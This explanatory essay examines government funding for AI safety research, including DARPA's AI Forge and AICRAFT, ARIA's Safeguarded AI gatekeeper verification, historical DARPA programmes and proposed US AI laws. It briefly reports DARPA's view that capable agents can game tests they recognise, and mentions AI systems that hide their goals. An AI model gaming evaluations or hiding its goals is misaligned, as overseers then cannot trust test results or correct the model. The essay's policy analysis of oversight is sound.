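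In the spring of 2026, DARPA paid the technology company AE Studio to run AICRAFT, a much smaller trial for researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. AE Studio believed that these researchers had more ideas than time to test them. It offered six of them a managed engineering team for two weeks each, in return for about two hours of their time a week. The most promising project could get another three months.

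AE Studio chose the projects itself and asked for risky ideas that would otherwise go untested. The design makes sense as a way to find out whether an experiment is feasible, and it costs little, but a disappointing result after two weeks would be weak evidence against the idea. Some people in the field objected to military funding on principle.

### Companies hold the models

DARPA justifies AI Forge by arguing that companies underfund the challenges it addresses because they have no immediate commercial payoff. This is plausible for needs specific to the military, such as fitting AI securely into old defence systems, but less so for reliability in general, because businesses also dislike AI systems that fail unpredictably or that outsiders can hijack.

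Companies may still do too little of this work, because a company that develops a better safety test bears the whole cost while its competitors and the public share the benefit. Public funding is therefore easier to justify for shared tools and tests than for reliability research as a whole. AI Forge fits this reasoning because it expects its projects to release their results under permissive open-source licences.

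The bigger obstacle is that companies have the most capable models and the computers to run them. Marge acknowledged this division in the NSF announcement, where he described universities as the source of basic research and future talent. IPTO could pay for the computers its researchers needed in the 1960s, but AI Forge has to arrange access to computers that others own. In the first cycle it is providing that access through the cloud, and applicants estimate how much computing or model credit they will need.

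Credits are enough to test how a model behaves. To study its internal workings, researchers usually need its weights, the numbers a developer sets during training, which companies guard closely. Universities can study freely downloadable models instead, but the results may not apply to the best models. The companies helped choose the challenges, which suggests that they want the answers and may make them more willing to help, but it also gave them a say in what the public pays for.

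Governments also fund AI research for purposes other than safety. The US Department of Energy's Genesis Mission pays for AI that speeds up scientific discovery. In *Multiple USC-led projects receive U.S. Department of Energy Genesis Mission awards*, Brooks (2026) reported that six of the selected projects involved researchers from the University of Southern California. People who call for more public AI research are therefore not necessarily calling for safety research.

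### Britain changes course

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), Britain's version of DARPA, is about three years old and growing quickly. Its *Annual Report and Accounts 2025–26* (2026) puts spending at £152.3 million in the year to March 2026, up from £30.7 million the year before, and ARIA has approved 15 programmes. Kathleen Fisher became chief executive in February 2026. She previously led DARPA's Information Innovation Office, which took IPTO's name three months later.

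Safeguarded AI, ARIA's programme on mathematical guarantees of safety, has a budget of £59 million, according to ARIA's *Funded projects*. It runs from mid-2024 to late 2027. ARIA originally wanted to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in critical areas under such guarantees. It hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a "gatekeeper", a system that checks the AI's actions against a formal specification.

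ARIA has since dropped much of that plan. Programme director Nora Ammann gives two reasons in her May 2026 thesis, *Safeguarded AI*. AI was improving faster than expected, so ARIA took £18 million it had set aside for fine-tuning machine learning models and spent it on mathematical tools. International agreement on gatekeepers also looked less likely to come in time.

The programme now builds open-source tools that AI agents can use to prove that software and other systems meet their specifications, starting with cybersecurity. Ammann cites as a precedent HACMS, a DARPA programme that Fisher created. Its verified software withstood sustained attacks by testers, including on a manned helicopter. Such proofs have always taken a lot of human work, and Ammann expects AI to do most of it. ARIA was still inviting cybersecurity proposals in September 2026, though it will support only a small number,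 according to its *Safeguarded AI* funding page.

ARIA probably made good use of the freedom that the ARPA model gives an agency. It stopped funding work that fast-improving commercial models might overtake, and chose work that should become easier as those models improve. But the original plan was also meant to change how companies deploy powerful AI, and better tools for proving software correct will do that only indirectly.

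### How patient the new programmes are

None of the new programmes gives researchers as much time and freedom as IPTO gave its main AI centres.

| Programme | Length of award | Who chooses | What researchers must deliver |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPTO's main AI centres, 1960s | Three years at a time, with long-running support | IPTO's director and programme managers, with approval from ARPA's director | Few specific results |
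| AI Forge | 12 months | Governing Council | A demonstration to the council |
| AICRAFT | Two weeks, with a possible three-month extension | AE Studio | Early evidence for or against an idea |
| Safeguarded AI | Varies, within a programme of about three and a half years | Programme director | Open-source tools or verified systems |

DARPA says it revises AI Forge's challenges so often because the research changes quickly. ARIA's experience supports this, since its plan for Safeguarded AI was out of date in less than two years. However, an agency can revise its goals without giving short awards. IPTO's researchers could change their plans mid-contract because they had promised so little in advance. A team with a 12-month project and a final demonstration has much less room to change course, and may prefer a problem it already knows how to solve. Martin Marietta had the same incentive when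 it prepared the Army's vehicle for its next demonstration.

Short awards are also a poor way to train people, and training people was IPTO's main achievement in AI. AI Forge is meant to build a "durable research ecosystem", and its budgets can cover students' stipends and tuition. But a doctorate usually takes about five years, and a professor with a 12-month award cannot promise a student funding for the other four. Universities can apply again about every six months, but a new proposal has to match the challenges in force at the time, which may have changed.

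### A Manhattan Project instead

In Politico in 2023, Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, proposed a far larger programme, which he called a Manhattan Project for AI safety. The government would bring the leading AI companies together to work on safety and build secure data centres, and companies would have to train and test their riskiest models there. Outside scientists would be able to study the inner workings of large models.

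Hammond's plan deals with access much better than AI Forge, because the government would own the computers and could set the terms of their use. The comparison with the atomic bomb is less convincing. By 1942 physicists had good reason to think a bomb was possible, and a test would show whether they had built one. Nobody can yet describe a finished solution to AI safety or say how to test for it, so a crash programme to produce one would depend on breakthroughs arriving on schedule, as Strategic Computing did.

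The case for secure data centres does not depend on that comparison, and they are the stronger part of the proposal. They would let a government support long-term research on frontier models without negotiating for access each time. But the government would first have to compel private companies to place their models in the centres, and no research agency has the power to do that.

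## What research money can and cannot steer

A government can steer AI by funding research, buying AI systems, or regulating the companies that build them. Research money affects only the people who accept it. As a buyer, the government can set conditions on the products it pays for, while a law applies to companies whether or not they want anything from the government.

IPTO relied mainly on research money, as AI Forge does now. In the AI Forge report, DARPA claims that concentrating on security and reliability "helps steer the broader AI community" towards capabilities that national security also needs. It expects this to happen indirectly, with university teams making progress on neglected problems and the leading AI companies then seeing less risk in investing in those problems.

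Research funding could steer companies on some safety problems. If a university finds an inexpensive way to make models more reliable, companies will probably use it, because their customers want reliable products. If the method slows a model down or delays its release, a company may agree with the research and still ignore it. Funding can reduce the expense of making models safer, but it cannot make a company accept the remaining expense, delays or slower performance.

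### How far a small budget reaches

DARPA once had much more influence over AI than it does now. The National Research Council finds that the agency provided most of the American support for AI research from the 1960s through the 1990s. Researchers who disliked its terms had few other sources of funding, which helps explain why Engelbart put up with Licklider's time-sharing plan.

Companies now have far more money than DARPA. Dow Jones' *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports the Bank of England's estimate that the largest cloud companies would issue over $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, more than twice as much as the year before. Figures for DARPA's entire 2026 budget range from about $4.3 billion to $4.5 billion, or roughly 1.4 to 1.5 percent of that sum.

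This is a crude comparison. Much of the borrowed money goes into data centres, and the bond figures exclude what companies spend from their own revenue. DARPA's budget covers many subjects besides AI, but DARPA is only one public funder. The federal computing research programme, NITRD, includes the Air Force and Army research laboratories, the Office of Naval Research and the National Security Agency, among others. Comparing public and private spending on safety research alone would be more useful, but companies rarely publish how much they spend on it.

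A small budget can also have a large effect where nobody else is funding the work. Newell recalled that support on DARPA's scale "had not been in our wildest imaginings". With it, AI at Carnegie Mellon grew from a project inside a business school into a separate department and later a college. If AI Forge did the same for interpretability at a few universities, it would be worthwhile no matter how much the cloud companies borrowed.

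A funder that founds a research field cannot choose the direction it later takes. Neural networks now dominate AI, although the planners of DARPA's Strategic Computing programme discounted them. Companies can also hire the people a public programme trains and give them other work.

### The government as a customer

In the 1950s the American government had great influence over the computer industry because it bought so much of what the industry made. Haigh notes in Communications of the ACM that IBM earned more in that decade from custom military systems than from its new lines of standard computers. IBM sold its first commercial model, the 701, almost entirely to government agencies and defence contractors. Federal officials managed the delivery schedule for the early machines.

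The Pentagon is still an enormous customer. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), the administration requested $295.3 billion in discretionary funds for procurement, research and testing in 2026, more than 60 times DARPA's budget. The request also covers ships and aircraft, so it indicates the Pentagon's size as a buyer, not its spending on AI.

AI companies depend less on the government than IBM did, because they sell widely to businesses and consumers. A company that dislikes the Pentagon's conditions can give up the contract, or meet them only in the version of its product that it sells to the military.

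### Military money and researchers' aims

Historians disagree about how much military funding shaped AI. As Haigh reports, Paul Edwards argued in *The Closed World* that under ARPA's influence AI became part of an impossible effort to enclose the United States in a protective bubble of high technology. Edwards also thought that military concerns with command and control fundamentally shaped Licklider's ideas about interactive computing. Yarden Katz goes further and holds that AI has always served militarism, American imperialism and capitalism, and that its changes of technique distract from this.

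Haigh is inclined to see AI's founders as "brilliant boondogglers" who diverted a little Cold War money to their own obsessions. Philip Agre, who trained at MIT, wrote that if AI was the military's servant, "it enjoyed a wildly indulgent master". Military agencies supplied about 80 percent of federal research funding in the 1950s, so taking their money revealed little about a researcher's politics. McCarthy, for example, visited the Soviet Union five times in the 1960s.

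Haigh's view fits the daily work of the 1960s laboratories better. But Edwards has a point about which problems received money, and a researcher with a generous grant might not notice the questions that nobody would fund. SRI's AI centre shows how both could be true. It set out to develop machines that could gather and transmit information "in a hostile environment", and built a robot called Shakey. According to the National Research Council, the robot required a lot of basic research on planning, language and vision, and some of those results lasted. The military purpose interfered little with this research until the funder changed its expectations and began to enforce that purpose. SRI then came under heavy criticism despite its lasting results.

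Katz's claim is harder to test. The Navy paid for the perceptron, an early neural network, while the Air Force and the Office of Naval Research supported Minsky, who favoured the rival approach, programming computers with logical rules. Military money alone therefore cannot explain why one approach displaced the other. If both approaches count equally as service to the military, it is hard to think of anything in AI's technical history that would contradict the claim.

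### Ornstein's critique of Strategic Computing

By 1983 DARPA was giving researchers less freedom. Severo Ornstein, who had helped to build ARPANET, criticised the plan for Strategic Computing together with Brian Smith and Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at Xerox. They observed that DARPA meant to focus researchers on military objectives, with strict timetables, instead of letting them choose their own direction. Their critique appeared in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1984. *Communications of the ACM* published a version in February 1985, which *Computers and People* reprinted that year.

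They said they objected to how DARPA planned to use AI, not to military projects or AI as such. DARPA had reasoned that battles were becoming too fast for people and too unpredictable for existing computers, so the military needed computers that could handle the unexpected. It expected to rely almost completely on automated systems for defence against nuclear missiles.

Ornstein and his co-authors replied that there might be no way to make reliable decisions in such conditions, with computers or with people. A moonrise and a flock of geese had each set off false alarms in missile warning systems. An operator had once mounted a training tape on the wrong drive, and the system reacted as if the simulation were real. People with common sense had always had time to step in, but faster weapons would leave them less.

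Salisbury quotes the critics as calling Strategic Computing a combination of "ordinary naivete, unwarranted optimism" and exaggeration, but in the 1985 text those words describe AI's unfulfilled promises in general. The critics' case against the programme itself was more specific. Even if DARPA had met its milestones and built a system that worked as planned, they would have worried if it persuaded politicians to leave people out of critical decisions.

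Part of the critique is out of date. The authors doubted that anyone could write down common sense as rules, and they cited machine translation as an unfulfilled promise of AI. Developers have since trained models on huge amounts of text instead of writing such rules, and machine translation is now routine.

Their argument about time has held up better. In the AI Forge report, DARPA still expects military AI to act faster than traditional human oversight allows. It also wants models that detect the limits of their competence and pause for human guidance when the stakes are high. That would improve on the 1983 plan, but someone would still need enough time to respond. In Tech Policy Press' *AI and National Security*, Suchman called Strategic Computing very similar to many of the things happening today.

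### Should alignment researchers take DARPA's money?

In early 2026, AE Studio's public invitation to join AICRAFT started an argument among people interested in AI safety. One critic wrote that militaries were the worst possible actors for misuse. The critic argued that aligning AI with a military's wishes would help the military build more dangerous systems, so an AI would also need firm principles of its own, such as peace and respect for the law. The critic found the invitation especially objectionable because they believed the United States was violating international law in Iran and Venezuela.

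Defenders of the programme replied that it funded basic research, as the National Science Foundation does. They said the Pentagon would build AI systems whether or not alignment researchers helped, and that a boycott would only make those systems worse. They also thought the military had a strong reason to solve alignment, since it could not safely deploy a system that hid its goals or behaved unpredictably in new conditions. One dismissed the idea of giving AI peaceful values as a wish rather than a technical proposal.

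The defenders are surely right that the Pentagon would go ahead anyway. AICRAFT was also so small that researchers would hardly have slowed the military down by boycotting it or improved the military's systems by taking part. The better argument for taking part is that other people could use the results, if researchers can publish them. One commenter asked whether they could, and who would own the work.

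The critic's objection holds even if the work is basic research, because that term describes how far the research is from a product, not who will use it. IPTO also paid for basic research in the 1960s and justified it by its use for command and control. The critic is also right that alignment with an operator does not determine what the operator wants, so better techniques for AI control could serve a bad intention as well as a good one. A researcher who turns the money down stays out of that work but gains no say over how the military uses AI.

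### Selling a programme with a foreign rival

Foreign competition made Strategic Computing easier to sell. Salisbury writes that America was in recession and alarmed by Japan's growing economic power, and that politicians were ready to pay for a response to Japan's Fifth Generation project. DARPA was also competing for attention with other huge projects, including President Reagan's proposed missile shield. Congress made its money conditional on concrete objectives and milestones, which helps explain why the program scheduled breakthroughs.

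In *On Optimism About New Military Technologies*, Herbert Lin (2026) finds similar pressures behind optimism about new military technology in general. He lists competition between the armed services and misrepresentation by programme managers who want resources, as well as wishful thinking. Managers need not be unusually dishonest for this to happen, because a careful manager may well lose to a careless one if funding goes to the most confident proposal.

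China is now the rival cited to justify government AI programs, as Japan was in the 1980s. The Trump administration gave its AI Action Plan the title *Winning the Race*, and DARPA says AI Forge should help ensure that "American AI dominance" rests on secure and reliable systems. The concern is better founded this time, because China is a much stronger competitor in AI than Japan turned out to be.

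Rivalry between countries helps justify funding for research that makes a system more dependable in battle, because both the military and safety researchers want that. It is a much weaker argument for safety measures that would delay a system or keep it out of use, since a government afraid of falling behind will be reluctant to wait.

### Documents written for an audience

Outsiders who want to check such promises may also be unable to trust the program's own documents. While writing their history, Roland and Shiman cited a document at a meeting of the project's advisory board. The participants dismissed it as cooked to meet the expectations of Congress. When the historians asked whether any document in Strategic Computing could be taken at face value, the participants could not think of one.

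As Roland and Shiman point out, the participants had a motive for calling the documents unreliable, since that would give their own recollections more weight. The historians therefore checked the interviews and documents against each other. They received more and better papers from the garages, attics and basements of former employees than from DARPA, whose computing office had lost many of its records in a move. They saw little sign of a cover-up, but they never got the full access DARPA had promised.

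This is a problem for oversight, because Congress was supposed to check the programme and was also the audience for the doctored document. An overseer needs evidence that nobody prepared for its benefit, such as raw test results and records of failed runs, and needs to talk to staff without their managers present. Someone who had watched the Army's vehicle between its four demonstrations would have known more about it than someone who read that it had passed them all.

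AI companies have similar reasons to present their work favourably, and outsiders have fewer ways to check. Roland and Shiman could use the Freedom of Information Act to get some of DARPA's records, but the act does not cover private companies.

### What a law could add

In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other advocacy groups complained to Senate leaders that AI companies decide how far their voluntary transparency commitments go. The groups asked for mandatory safety standards and independent audits. AI Forge has the same limitation, because DARPA cannot use a university grant to inspect a company unwilling to cooperate.

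Congress was considering three major AI bills in early December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is less prescriptive and would set no binding federal safety standards.

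The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, is the strongest of the three. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies released them or used them internally. This would partly solve the problem Roland and Shiman had, since the evaluators could run their own tests instead of relying on what a company wrote for them. The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. That would give companies a financial reason to adopt safety methods that slow their products down, which a research grant to a university cannot do.

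The draft would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, one of DARPA's partners in AI Forge, limit how fast companies' AI capabilities grow and require human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let the center ban fully automated AI research.

To enforce such a limit, though, the center would need a good way to measure capabilities. In the AI Forge report, DARPA acknowledges that today's static tests do not credibly predict how AI agents perform in the real world, and that capable agents can game a test once they recognise it. A company could meet a badly chosen standard without making its models safer. Public research money could pay for a better test.

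Researchers may not have much time to develop what the regulator needs. If the SAFE AI Act passed, the Commerce Secretary could almost immediately issue emergency orders to halt a model, but most of the other measures would not take effect for 18 months. A 12-month AI Forge project that started the day the bill became law would finish only six months before the regulator needed its results.
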